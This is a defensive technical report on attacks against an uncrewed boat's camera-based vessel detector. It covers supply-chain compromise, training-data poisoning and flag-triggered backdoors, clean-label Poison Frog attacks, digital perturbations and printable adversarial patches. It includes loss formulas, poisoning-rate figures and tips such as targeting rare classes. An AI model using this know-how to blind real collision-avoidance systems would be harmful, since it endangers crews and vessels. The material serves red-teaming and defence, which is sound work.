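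Records of where each software release came from helped investigators reconstruct an attack described in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, the site that distributes most Python packages. The attacker published two rounds of malicious releases. Signed records showed that the first round had come through the project's own build process, so investigators knew where to look. The second round had no such records and no matching activity in the repository. The attacker had uploaded those packages with an old access token that nobody had cancelled.

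PyPI advises developers to lock each package to an exact version and checksum (a hash of the package file). A team that had done this would have stayed on its existing clean version during the attack. The lock also blocks security fixes, so someone has to review and approve new versions regularly, which requires an accurate inventory. PyPI names four malicious releases, while the OSV record lists all six from 8.3.41 to 8.3.46 as affected. A cautious owner would search for all six, but can't if the records list only "YOLOv8" without the package version.

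The recent public evidence on shared datasets consists mainly of official warnings. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025) is a joint information sheet on protecting the data used to train and operate AI. Its advice, as summarised in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025), includes using authoritative sources where possible and keeping a cryptographically signed database of where data came from. Bauza's scraped images would fit the first recommendation poorly, but the second would still be practical if the developers saved each image's web address, download date and hash. They should also keep the image itself, because whoever controls the address can later replace the image there.

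NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), an edition of guidance that Australia first issued in October 2025, divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The revised guidance recommends quarantining and testing data before fully adopting it, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). Developers of a vessel's detector could store newly scraped images separately, check the labels, look for patterns that recur on unrelated boats, and train a trial model before adding the images to the main set.

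Hardware can arrive compromised too. Axel Durbec, a technical project manager at the naval technology company Exail, told European Security & Defence about cases in which attackers had physically tampered with systems at the production site, installing malware that would give them remote access once a navy put the system into operation. This is one manager's account and is hard to check, but it supports the Plymouth team's advice to control physical access to a USV, particularly during transport and storage, when a boat may sit unattended with its computer on board.

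### What a review misses and what sea trials miss

Trials at sea will probably miss a backdoor unless the testers happen to display its trigger. A reviewer can spot suspicious changes without knowing the trigger, such as an unexplained edit to 40 label files at two in the morning. The reviewer can also find problems that don't affect how the boat behaves during a trial, such as an account that still belongs to a former contractor or an old copy of the model on a forgotten server.

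Reviewing records has limits. If nobody logged access to the images last year, a reviewer can report the gap but cannot establish whether anyone exploited it. An insider with permission to edit labels may leave a log entry that looks like ordinary work. Even if the records show no problems, a reviewer cannot tell from them how well a detector will work at sea.

At sea, Walter and colleagues found that the sun's position was a key influence on whether the backdoor attack worked, and that it also affected ordinary detection. Salt on the camera housing and drops of water appeared to weaken both the detector and the attack. The team did not measure these effects separately, so the results show their direction but not their size. Inspecting file permissions would not have revealed these effects. A design reviewer can now ask whether the training images include views through a salty lens, and whether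 an infrared camera could cover the hours when the sun is low.

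## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An intruder who gains access to a developer's stored images can poison them for different purposes. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, for instance by swapping labels at random. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to cause one particular error without affecting the model's other outputs. That error might affect a whole class, such as sailboats, or a single test image, which is the only case that *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* calls "targeted". A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker chose before training.

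A backdoored model can pass validation, the accuracy check that developers run on images held back from training. Randomly swapping labels is a poor way to attack a vessel because, as Walter and colleagues point out, the model would do badly in validation, so its owner would probably never install it.

### The attacker's problem and the victim's

The attacker chooses data, and somebody else trains a model on it. Researchers therefore write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let *D* be the clean training data, *P* the poisoned images and labels, and *θ* the model's parameters. The training loss *T* measures how far the model's answers are from the labels in the training files. The attacker's loss *A* is low when the finished model makes the errors the attacker wants. With "argmin" meaning the choice that makes a quantity as small as possible, the two problems are:

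Victim: θ̂(P) = argmin over θ of T(θ, D ∪ P)

Attacker: P̂ = argmin over P of A(θ̂(P))

The victim's line describes ordinary training on data that secretly includes *P*. The attacker's line measures success on the trained model. For a backdoor, *A* is the sum of two parts. The first compares the model's outputs on ordinary images with the true labels, so the model stays accurate enough for someone to install it. The second compares its outputs on images containing the trigger with the attacker's false label.

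Finding an exact solution is impractical for a large network because each candidate *P* requires a new training run. At a hypothetical two hours per run, 1,000 candidates would take 83 days. Attackers take shortcuts instead. They can train their own model and hope the victim's is similar, or they can skip the optimisation and use a bold pattern with false labels. The Plymouth team did the latter.

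### False labels, true labels and untouched images

Dirty-label poisoning pairs an image with the wrong label, such as a picture of a fishing boat labeled as a seabird. Anyone who compares the two can see the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the label is correct and the attacker makes small changes to the pixels. This suits an attacker who can publish images but can't edit the developer's label files. In a survey of clean-label backdoors, Yasur, Lederer and colleagues consider the threat especially relevant when training data comes from untrusted or outsourced sources, and Bauza's developers scraped some of their images from the web.

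One clean-label method is called Poison Frog. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, applied it to images of ships. It exploits the difference between what a person sees and the features a network computes, meaning the internal numbers on which the network bases its choice of class. Suppose an attacker wants a model to take a certain boat for a ferry. The attacker starts with a base image *b* of a ferry and a target image *t* of the boat, and searches for a poison image *p* that makes this sum small:

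‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here *f* gives an image's features, and the number *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the boat, while the second keeps its pixels close to the ferry. A person correctly labels the result "ferry". The model then learns to associate features like the boat's with ferries, so it classifies the real boat as a ferry. That particular view of the boat triggers the error, without a flag or other added pattern.

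An attacker who can reach only the label files can also plant a backdoor. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor* describes a method in which the attacker changes labels and leaves every image untouched. The trigger is a combination of objects that already occurs in some of the images. At sea, it might be a kayak and a buoy in the same view. If the developer had computed hashes for the images but not for the label files, checking them would not reveal the change.

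### Why detectors differ from image classifiers

Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. An object detector has to decide how many objects there are, where each one is and what it is, so an attacker has more ways to make it fail. Chan and colleagues described these in 2022 in *BadDet*, an early study of backdoors in detectors. The table uses the three types of attack defined in *ODPure* (2026), a paper on cleaning up backdoored detectors, and adds what each would mean for Bauza.

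| Attack | What the poisoned labels teach | What the model does when the trigger appears | Bauza's response if the link is down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassification | A correct box with the wrong class | Finds the boat and misnames it | Stops anyway, unless the software ignores the new class |
| Disappearance | No box around the boat | Misses the boat | Sails on |
| Generation | A box where there is no object | Reports a ghost | Stops and loiters |

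A later attack, Detector Collapse, can produce all three effects across an entire scene with a single backdoor, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026). *DETOUR* (2026) describes another, AnywhereDoor, whose trigger works anywhere in the image and can cause different kinds of failure. Physical triggers came soon after digital ones. *CIS-BA* (2025) credits the first physical attack on a detector to a team that used a T-shirt, and notes that triggers which need image editing are of limited use outside the laboratory.

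Detectors are also harder to poison reliably. A trigger may cover a small part of a large picture, at any distance and angle, and the model has to connect it with one object among several. *BadDet+* (2026) criticises earlier attacks because their designers tested triggers only at fixed positions on the object, and found that these attacks still failed in some cases even with much more poisoned data. Its own, stronger attack changes the training loss, so the attacker needs control of the training code as well as the data. The build-process compromise at Ultralytics suggests that attackers can get this kind of access, but it requires much more than putting a few bad images on a website.

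### The flag test at sea

The Plymouth team's attack used false labels. Walter and colleagues added a multicoloured pattern to stored images, varying its size, angle, position and transparency. Where a vessel carried the pattern, they changed its class from "vessel" to a new class called "trigger". The anticollision software did not treat "trigger" as a detection, so it ignored vessels misclassified this way. Relabelling them as "seabird" would not have worked, because Bauza would still have stopped for them.

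At sea, the team flew the pattern as a flag on another vessel. The poisoned model detected that vessel normally until the flag came into view. It then misread the vessel at once, even from a significant distance, and the USV ran into it. The paper doesn't name the USV, but it was probably Yellow Tin, the stand-in for risky tests. A person presumably controlled the throttle, so the test shows only that the software failed to issue a stop command.

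The team tested patterns ranging in size from an A4 sheet to a PVC banner of two metres by one, and in colour from rainbow to marine camouflage. Bright patterns fooled the model from further away than camouflaged ones, and large patterns from further away than small ones. Geometry explains much of the effect of size, because the long side of an A4 sheet is about 0.3 metres and looks as wide from 30 metres as the banner does from 200. At 5 knots, a boat covers 30 metres in about 12 seconds.

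Range matters even more for Bauza. If the model detects a boat at 150 metres, before the pattern appears large enough to work, the vessel stops and loiters until its link returns. A trigger that takes effect at 30 metres is then too late. An attacker would need a pattern that works as soon as the boat is detectable, or a place such as a breakwater where the boat first comes into view at close range. The most effective patterns were also the most conspicuous, so anyone watching the camera picture would have a fair chance of noticing a two-metre rainbow banner above a boat with no box around it.

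The results were steadier when the sun was behind the travelling vessel, presumably because it then lit the face of the flag. Salt and water on the camera housing seemed to weaken the trigger as well as ordinary detection, so bad weather can hinder the attacker as well as help.

Walter and colleagues published no success rate over repeated trials. They don't report how many approaches the team made with the flag showing, how many ended in a missed vessel, or at what range each failure began. The published pair of images compares the poisoned model with and without the flag, but a large banner might also confuse a clean model by covering part of the hull. Testing an unpoisoned copy with the same flag, as a control, would have shown how much of the failure came from the poison. The result still demonstrates that a poisoned detector can make a real boat fail at sea, though how often it would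 do so is unknown.

### How altered validation data hid the attack

The team's changes to the validation and test data helped to conceal the attack. Developers normally split one collection into training, validation and test sets, so some vessels with the pattern would end up in the sets used for checking. The false labels made answers of "trigger" count as correct for those vessels. With accurate labels, these answers would have counted as mistakes, and someone might have noticed a cluster of identical mistakes.

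Even a test on clean images from a separate source would not reveal the backdoor, because no boat in those images would fly the flag. Such a test would expose a cruder attack that Walter and colleagues also describe, in which the vessels in all three sets carry the watermark and the model learns to recognise them by it. That model does well in every check on the developers' own data but misses ordinary boats at sea.

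A class named "trigger" would stand out to anyone who read the dataset's list of classes. A real attacker would more likely reuse an existing class that the vessel ignores, or delete the box. Developers should compare the class list with the one they wrote, but they shouldn't expect this check to catch a careful attacker.

### One video misread, another unaffected

Lee and Lee tested a different idea, without a boat or a flag. In their scenario, pirates film an approach to a ship, use the footage to make poisoned images, and publish them in a dataset that looks useful. A developer trains a collision-avoidance system on the dataset. When the pirates later approach the target ship in a similar place, the system mistakes their boat for a ferry.

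To try this, Lee and Lee trained YOLOv5, an earlier relative of Bauza's detector, on a mixture of clean and poisoned ship images. The model looked healthy on its ordinary test set. Of the boxes that it labelled "boat", 99.2% were right, and it found 88.6% of the boats. The two authors then ran it on two video clips:

| Clip | Frames | Not detected | Misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MVI_1470 | 168 | 0 | 168 |
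| MVI_1469 | 528 | 2 | 0 |

The poison was almost certainly built for MVI_1470. The method makes one poisoned image for each frame of the clip it targets, and Lee and Lee attribute the misclassification to the poisoning of that target. On this reading, MVI_1469 shows what the same model does with a scene the attacker did not prepare for, which is to work normally. (The written scenario muddles the roles. It takes a boat as the base image, which by the paper's own explanation would make ferries look like boats. The reported result, boats taken for ferries, needs a ferry as the base.)

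The result of 168 out of 168 is closer to one success than to 168, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and the whole clip would last under six seconds at 30 frames a second. The results table also has no row for a clean model on the same frames. If a clean model also mistook the boat for a ferry, the poisoning would explain little of the result.

Narrow targeting makes such an attack hard to detect but may also make it unreliable. Because the model fails only on scenes like the filmed one, an ordinary test set is very unlikely to contain the failure, and a red team that doesn't know the target could search for a long time. But the pirates have to recreate the scene they filmed. A different boat, another angle or the low sun of early morning might change the features enough for the model to classify the vessel as a boat again, and the experiment did not test a second approach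 to the same scene. Lee and Lee describe the conditions as limited.

The model also detected the boat in all 168 frames of MVI_1470, but mislabelled it. A vessel that stops or gives way for any contact would still have done so. The attack would matter to a ship whose software sounds an alarm for small boats but not for ferries.

A later study, Ingle, Patil and Pawale's *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (2025), also used Poison Frog on ship images and reports retraining YOLOv5 on the poisoned data, but it does not confirm these results. It never states how many poisoned images were added, and its tables show accuracy at different strengths of evasion attack, which changes the images that the finished model receives and requires no poisoning.

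The only result that could come from poisoning is a rise in rafts mistaken for boats, and it is hard to use as evidence. The dataset's seven classes don't include "raft", and the paper gives the share of rafts mistaken for boats as 36.1% in one place and 20.7% in another. Two tables also give different accuracies after the same attack at the same strength, 68.1% and 74.2%. Ingle and colleagues may well have retrained the model as they describe, but their numbers don't separate the effect of poisoned training from the effect of altered test images. Lee and Lee's experiment still lacks a clear independent replication on ship images.

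### How little poison is enough

Published estimates of how much training data an attacker must poison vary widely. Walter and colleagues cite one study that suggests less than 0.1% can be enough, and another in which poisoning 3% of the data cut accuracy by 11%. These figures don't conflict, because the two attacks had different aims, and changing one prediction takes far less poisoned data than ruining a model's overall performance. Walter and colleagues do not report what share of the images they altered for their own attack on Bauza.

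The best recent measurements come from classifiers. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) describes backdoors that real objects can trigger. In one experiment, the attackers wanted a model to classify a cat beside a tennis ball as a koala. They faintly altered 27 correctly labelled koala pictures, none of which contained a ball. After the victim retrained the whole network, the model classified about 75% of the photographs of a cat with a ball as koalas.

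Those 27 pictures were 0.23% of the training set, but they were also 10% of the koalas, and the second figure is the more informative one. Dao and colleagues varied it with the size of the pixel changes held constant:

| Share of the target class poisoned | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 39.1% |
| 10% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 93.2% |

An attacker who can poison only a few images would therefore pick a rare class as the false answer. Lee and Lee's dataset has 125,872 labelled vessels and ships but only 1,926 sailboats. Ten per cent of the sailboats is about 193 objects, compared with almost 12,600 for the vessels and ships. Developers spot-checking their labels could reasonably start with their smallest classes.

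These rates probably overstate how well the attack works. The researchers built the poison from half of their trigger photographs, then measured success on all of them. They also assumed that the attacker knew the design of the victim's model. When they built the poison against a different design, success fell to between 0% and 2.4%. Building it against four designs at once restored the success rate, but the victim's design was among the four. Needing to know the design would be only a modest obstacle to attacking Bauza, because its developers had started from a public one.

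Dao and colleagues also pasted a digital picture of the tennis ball into training images with false labels, much as the Plymouth team pasted its flag pattern. After full retraining, a real ball set off that backdoor only 26.6% of the time, and a real phone, in a similar test, 1.2%. When they used photographs of the real objects with false labels, the rates were 73.0% and 56.4%. The Plymouth attack may have carried over better to a real object, because a flat, bright flag resembles its digital copy more closely than a ball does and the team varied the pattern's size and angle, but it is impossible to say how much better without repeated trials.

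*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, used 21,238 face images and seven everyday accessories, and found that an attack's success depended on the trigger, the poisoning method and the pair of classes. A red team therefore can't conclude that a vessel resists poisoning because an attack with one flag failed, since it has tested only one of many combinations.

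### Looking for poisoned images

The Plymouth team also built a defence, a neural network that sorts training images into clean and suspicious. It detected 71% of poisoned images that it had not seen before (a recall of 0.71), and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned (a precision of 0.88).

Suppose a dataset contains 100 poisoned images, and the tool catches 71 and misses 29. If those 71 make up 88% of its alarms, it raises about 81 alarms (71 ÷ 0.88), and about 10 of them are for clean images.

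In a real dataset, poison is likely to be much rarer than in a test of the tool, and precision then falls even though the tool itself hasn't changed. The reason is that false alarms come from the clean images, and there are now many more of those. With *π* for the share of images that are poisoned, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of clean images that the tool flags by mistake:

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

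Walter and colleagues do not state how many clean images were in their test. If there were as many clean as poisoned, *f* was about 9.7%, and the tool would perform as follows on a dataset of 10,000 images:

| Poisoned images | Caught | Clean images flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 3,550 | 484 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 710 | 871 | 45% |
| 100 | 71 | 958 | 7% |
| 10 | 7 | 967 | 0.7% |

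If the test had nine clean images for every poisoned one, the implied *f* would be much lower, about 1.1%, and the precision with 100 poisoned images would be around 40%. The published scores fit either case, so an owner should ask for the false-alarm rate on clean images before relying on a tool like this.

Even if only 7% of the images it flags are poisoned, the tool saves work. A reviewer would look through roughly 1,030 images instead of 10,000 and find 71 of the 100 poisoned ones, provided the poison is visible to a person. Clean-label poison is often invisible, and label-only poison doesn't change the image. Walter and colleagues present the tool as a way to pick out images for closer inspection.

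The poisoned images that the tool misses may still be enough for an attack to work. A recall of 0.71 would have cut the poison in the koala experiments from 10% of the class to 2.9%, lowering the attack's success rate from about 65% to between 17% and 39%. This assumes that the tool catches the kind of poison used in those experiments equally well, which is generous. If inspection turns up even a few poisoned images, it is sensible to distrust everything from the same source, including the images that the tool passed.

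### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

Fine-tuning a suspect model on some clean images is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, as Walter and colleagues note, and the two-level problem suggests why. Training adjusts parameters to reduce errors. A backdoored model makes few errors on clean images, and none of them involve the trigger, so reducing them requires little change to the parameters that respond to it.

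In *Data Poisoning in Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University, Song tried a more direct remedy by retraining image classifiers on a small set of correctly labeled images that contained the trigger. This weakened the backdoor considerably without harming ordinary performance, but it worked only when the type of trigger was known. The Plymouth team could have repaired its own model this way after the flag test, but an owner who knows only that backdoors exist could not.

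Some defences use trigger inversion, which tries to recover the trigger from the model by searching for a small pattern that causes the same failure on many images. Finding one is evidence of a backdoor. Versions designed for classifiers usually assume one label per image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* describes ODSCAN, which adapts the search to detectors, and a second method that looks for disagreement between two internal stages of a model. The second method suits detectors that first propose regions and then classify them. YOLO models do both in one pass, so the method would not apply directly to Bauza.

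Attackers also adapt to defences. Dao and colleagues tested their attack against 15 defences and found that it resisted most of them. Two filters caught some of the poisoned data but often raised many false alarms on clean data, and one method that rebuilds the model did well. Walter and colleagues mention another attack in which the trigger is the rotation of an ordinary object, so there is no strange pattern to find.

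The most reliable fix is to discard the model and train a new one from starting parameters and images that the developers can trace to a trusted source. This is practical for a model that takes as little compute to train as Bauza's, but it depends on records kept before the attack. For a vessel already at sea, a second sensor offers some protection even if nobody finds the trigger, because a flag that hides a boat from the camera does not remove its radar echo.

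## Adversarial patches and altered camera images

An evasion attack leaves the detection model intact and changes the images it receives, whereas data poisoning corrupts the model's training data. An intruder on the vessel's computer can alter the image data directly, which researchers call a digital perturbation. Someone without that access can put an adversarial patch in front of the camera.

A digital perturbation usually changes every pixel slightly, while a patch changes only the pixels it covers but can change them completely. Much of the published evidence on ships concerns digital perturbations and is a poor guide to what a printed pattern on a boat would do.

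### Small changes to every pixel

Training reduces the loss *J*, the gap between a model's answer and the wanted one, by adjusting the parameters *θ*. An evasion attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image. With open-box access, the attacker can calculate the gradient ∇ₓJ, which gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value rose. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient in a single step:

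X′ = X − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, X, y_target))

Here *X* is the original image, *X′* the altered one, *y_target* the answer the attacker wants, and *ε* the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. In another common version, the attacker uses the true label and a plus sign, which moves the image away from the correct answer.

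Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 8. The new value is 112 or 128, and few people would notice. But the effects add up. If *gᵢ* is the gradient for pixel value *i*, then to a first approximation:

J(θ, X′, y_target) ≈ J(θ, X, y_target) − ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|

A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million pixel values, so the sum can be large even when every term is tiny. This may be why changing only a few pixels had little effect on Bauza's detector. Walter and colleagues tried altering a single pixel, which had fooled classifiers on small, low-resolution images, but found it less effective on their high-resolution images. Altering 50 pixels had limited success.

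Their whole-image attack did work, lowering a boat's score from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3. The caption under the altered picture gives the gradient formula, but according to the text, an evolutionary search produced the picture. This kind of search starts with random changes, keeps those that lower the score most, then combines and varies them over many rounds. It needs the model's scores but not its parameters, so the picture is evidence of what a closed-box attacker could do.

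Lee and Lee (2023), in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the damage on a larger scale. They trained YOLOv5 normally on ship images, then ran it on 120 altered copies of the test set. To make the copies, they used four gradient methods at five strengths on six image classifiers. None of the six was the detector under attack, so the results depend on transfer. (The paper describes the attack as poisoning of training data, but its accuracy figures come from altered test images.) On unaltered images the detector's accuracy was 0.896. The table gives the range across the six classifiers for the single-step method and for projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps:

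| ε (as a share of the full pixel range) | Change on a 0–255 scale | Accuracy, single step | Accuracy, many small steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | About 3 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.81–0.84 |
| 0.1 | About 26 | 0.36–0.61 | 0.61–0.73 |
| 0.3 | About 77 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.59–0.71 |

At the weakest setting, where the alteration is hard to see, the detector lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. In the bottom row, where accuracy collapsed, the alteration is heavy visible noise. Lee and Lee's results include no test with random noise of equal strength, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the attack's design and how much from a badly degraded picture. The many-step figures level off because that attack's twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.2, short of the full allowance of 0.3.

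### Why the live camera feed is a poor target

To use a perturbation against a vessel at sea, an attacker has to insert it between the camera and the detector. As Walter and colleagues note, an intruder with that access could probably just take over the boat. Even an intruder who could change only the images would have little need to compute a perturbation from gradients, because replaying a recording of empty water would hide any boat.

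Time is another obstacle. At 60 frames a second, the attacker has about 17 milliseconds per frame. Assuming each try takes 5 milliseconds, an evolutionary search that tries 2,000 versions of an image would need 10 seconds, during which the camera would take 600 new frames. A single gradient step is much faster, but it requires the model's parameters.

An attacker might avoid the time limit. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) describes a "universal" perturbation, which an attacker computes once in advance and adds to every frame. The frame rate is then no longer much of a barrier, and the remaining difficulty is almost entirely in gaining access.

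That argument is strong for Bauza but could be weaker for another vessel. If the camera is a networked device with its own software, an intruder might control it without reaching the steering, and sending false images would then be the most harmful attack available. A red team should find out whether the camera and steering are separate, and whether the detector's computer can verify that its images came from the camera unaltered.

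### How an attacker designs a patch

A patch has to work on images that the attacker has never seen. The boat will be nearer or further away, turned to one side, in sun or under cloud. The attacker therefore searches for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

P* = argmin over P of E[ max over b of s_b(A(P, x, l, t)) ]

In this formula, *x* is a picture of a boat, *l* is the patch's position, and *t* is its size, angle and lighting. The function *A* pastes the patch *P* into *x* according to *l* and *t*. Each *b* is a candidate box that overlaps the boat, and *s_b* is its vessel score. *E* is the average over *x*, *l* and *t*.

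The attack uses the maximum score because one remaining box is enough to reveal the boat. Suppose the detector proposes three boxes around a fishing boat, with scores of 0.57, 0.44 and 0.35 (the last two are invented). A patch that pushes only the first score below the 0.3 threshold doesn't hide the boat, since the software still reports the second box. The attacker has to repeatedly lower whichever score is highest until none reaches the threshold.

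RED-AI's published formula instead maximises the probability of the label *ŷ*, which the text defines as the true label. A red team that used the formula as printed would get a useless patch, because it would make the detector more certain of the boat. The formula makes sense if *ŷ* is a false label that the attacker wants, and it may come from work on that kind of attack. To hide a boat, the search for a patch has to minimise the detection score, and the picture that Walter and colleagues published shows that effect.

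An attacker who wants to print the pattern needs further terms. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, minimise a weighted sum:

L = αL_det + βL_tv + γL_nps

*L_det* is the highest detection score. *L_tv* grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so keeping it low gives smooth areas of colour that a camera can still resolve from a distance. *L_nps* measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts. A pattern that needs fine detail or an unprintable shade of green may fail on a ship's hull even if it works on a screen.

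With open-box access, the attacker calculates how each pixel of the patch affects *L* and adjusts all the pixels together. Without it, the attacker can run an evolutionary search using only the model's scores. The Plymouth team's search for a patch used a population of 20 over 100 generations, or roughly 2,000 trials. That is quick on a computer with a copy of the model, but it wouldn't work against a vessel at sea, because each trial would require another approach to the vessel and the attacker couldn't see the scores. A closed-box attacker therefore still needs to query either the real model or a stand-in.

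### The boat that disappeared from one image

Walter and colleagues tested their evolved patch on the rainy photograph in which their detector had given a vessel a score of 0.57. When they digitally added the patch over the wheelhouse, the detector no longer reported the vessel.

This shows that a pattern covering part of a boat can hide it from Bauza's detector in one picture, but the pattern itself may not have mattered. The detector probably recognises a vessel partly by its wheelhouse, and the score in this picture was already low without the patch. A plain grey square in the same place might have lowered it too. The published comparison is between the boat with and without the patch, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the wheelhouse.

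Liu and colleagues included this kind of control when they tested patches on ships photographed from above, as in satellite images, using three sizes of YOLOv5. Patches of random noise hid 7% to 11% of the ships, while designed patches hid 49% to 58%, so most of the effect came from the design, at least from overhead. A deck seen from above is wide, flat and mostly unobstructed, while a bow seen from another boat has much less room for a patch. Even so, Liu and colleagues consider their success rate low compared with attacks on everyday photographs, because a patch covers only a small part of a large ship.

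### How often patches hide a vessel

Reifschneider's study comes closest to testing a patch seen across the water. Its cameras stand on shore and watch for hostile USVs. The patch has to hide a boat, as it would in Bauza's attack, but from a defended port rather than from another vessel.

Reifschneider placed a square patch on the lower hull, typically about 35% as wide as the shorter side of the box around the craft. If that side were 2 metres, the patch would be about 70 centimetres wide. The search varied scale, rotation, motion blur, glare, spray, camera angle and sea state, and kept the patch smooth and close to printable colours. The patch was digital, as in the other studies.

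| Study and view | What the attacker built the patch on | Share of vessels hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reifschneider, from shore | The model under attack | 18% and 23% |
| Reifschneider, from shore | A different size of model from the same family | 18–29% |
| Reifschneider, from shore | A model with a different architecture | 5–8% |
| Liu and colleagues, from above | The model under attack | 49–58% |
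| Liu and colleagues, from above | A different size of model from the same family | 31–50% |

The shore results come from few images. The two rates for the model under attack are 6 hidden craft out of 33 and 8 out of 35, so both are very uncertain and the gap between 18% and 29% means little. The difference between a familiar and an unfamiliar architecture is larger, but it also comes from few images.

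Bad weather can hide a boat without a patch, so Reifschneider's reported rates exclude craft that the detector missed under the same conditions before the patch was added. Among the rest, the most severe glare or spray raised the share of hidden craft by up to 22 percentage points. At sea, however, salt and water on the lens seemed to weaken the Plymouth team's backdoor flag. The contrast makes sense because a poisoned model has to recognise its trigger, so anything that blurs the trigger weakens the attack, while a hiding patch only has to reduce a detection score that spray has already lowered.

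None of 420 attempts made a detector relabel a hostile craft as a fishing or recreational boat, though the attempts reused the same 33 to 37 usable images for each detector. Reifschneider contrasts this with an earlier attack on cars, in which a patch changed the label "car" to "bus" in over 90% of trials. He suggests smaller targets, scarcer training data and differences in detectors or viewing conditions as possible reasons. Relabelling is possible for at least some maritime models. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans* shows an image in which a detector labelled a warship as a person after adversarial manipulation. On Bauza, either label would stop the boat, so only an attack that hides an object from the detector would matter.

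### Whether patches transfer between detectors

Walter and colleagues rate patches among the most likely attacks on Bauza, partly because patches are "fairly transferable" between models. If that is right, an attacker could design a patch using a downloaded detector, without access to Bauza's own. The team cited earlier research for this claim and did not test it themselves.

The patch results above support the claim for closely related models. Liu and colleagues' patches kept much of their effect when tested on a different model among the three sizes of YOLOv5. In Reifschneider's test, switching between a small and a large YOLO11 made no clear difference, but success fell to between 5% and 8% against RT-DETR, a detector that uses a different kind of neural network called a transformer.

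That fall may have occurred because the patch failed to transfer or because RT-DETR is harder to fool. In their later paper on sensor fusion, Walter and colleagues cite studies suggesting that transformers for images are generally more robust than older designs. Reifschneider used RT-DETR only as an unseen target, so there is no rate for patches designed directly against it. With that rate, a red team could tell the two explanations apart.

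Both studies also made transfer easier than it would be for Bauza's attacker. Liu and colleagues trained all their detectors on one set of images, and so did Reifschneider. An attacker could guess that Bauza uses YOLOv8, but would not have the private images the developers trained it on.

Manasut and colleagues tested how much shared images matter, though for perturbations of the whole image. They trained six YOLO models on each of seven combinations of three public ship datasets, making 42 detectors. They then used each detector to generate an attack on each of the 42, including itself, for a total of 1,764 attacks. The perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255 and were meant to make the attacked detector report ships that did not exist.

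The measure of success was the proportional drop in mAP50, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. When YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 was the source, the average drop was about 11%. This average includes attacks in which the source and victim had images in common or were even the same model.

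For source detectors trained on a single dataset, the paper also reports the average drop among victims that shared no training images with the source. It was 7.4%, 6.4% or 2.2%, depending on the dataset. The smallest drop was for ABOships-PLUS, which contains mostly small vessels. Detectors trained on ABOships-PLUS produced an average drop of 13.5% when victims with shared images were included, so a large part of the apparent transfer seems to have come from shared data.

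Manasut and colleagues also conclude that the choice of YOLO version made no significant difference without shared images. This finding is less secure than the others because the two groups may have been mixed up in that part of the analysis. They count 1,332 attacks without shared images and 432 with them, but their seven combinations of datasets imply the reverse.

These percentages cannot be converted into a success rate for patches. An 11% fall in mAP50 does not mean the detector missed 11% of boats, and the attacks added false ships instead of hiding real ones. The perturbations covered sea and sky as well as the vessels, so painting a hull could not reproduce them.

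The study gives reason to doubt that a shared architecture is enough for a patch to work on another model. The most relevant case for Bauza, which remains untested, is a patch designed on a public YOLOv8 and used against another YOLOv8 trained on different images of ships. Red teams could test this cheaply on a computer by training a stand-in model on public data and trying patches designed on it against the owner's model.

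### From an image file to the side of a boat

All the patch rates above come from digital images. In *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and colleagues (2023) evaluated AI attacks on real vessels in their working environment. Several attacks worked, with varying severity, and their effects differed from those in simpler laboratory settings. These findings support testing at sea, but they don't show how often printed patches hide boats.

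Distance is one reason to expect a difference. At 200 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view captures a stretch of sea about 231 metres wide. Detectors often shrink images before analysing them, and Manasut and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used 640 by 640 pixels. If the software shrinks a picture from 3,840 pixels across to 640, a patch one metre wide covers about three pixels at 200 metres and about 11 at 50 metres. A pattern three pixels wide is only a few blocks of colour, so most of the design that worked on a close-up photograph is lost.

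An attacker could use a larger patch, as the Plymouth team did with its two-metre banner, but it would be easier for people to notice and harder to keep flat. On a moving boat, the patch also bends, tilts and gets wet. The simulations used in a patch search account for some of these effects, but only as well as they match real conditions at sea.

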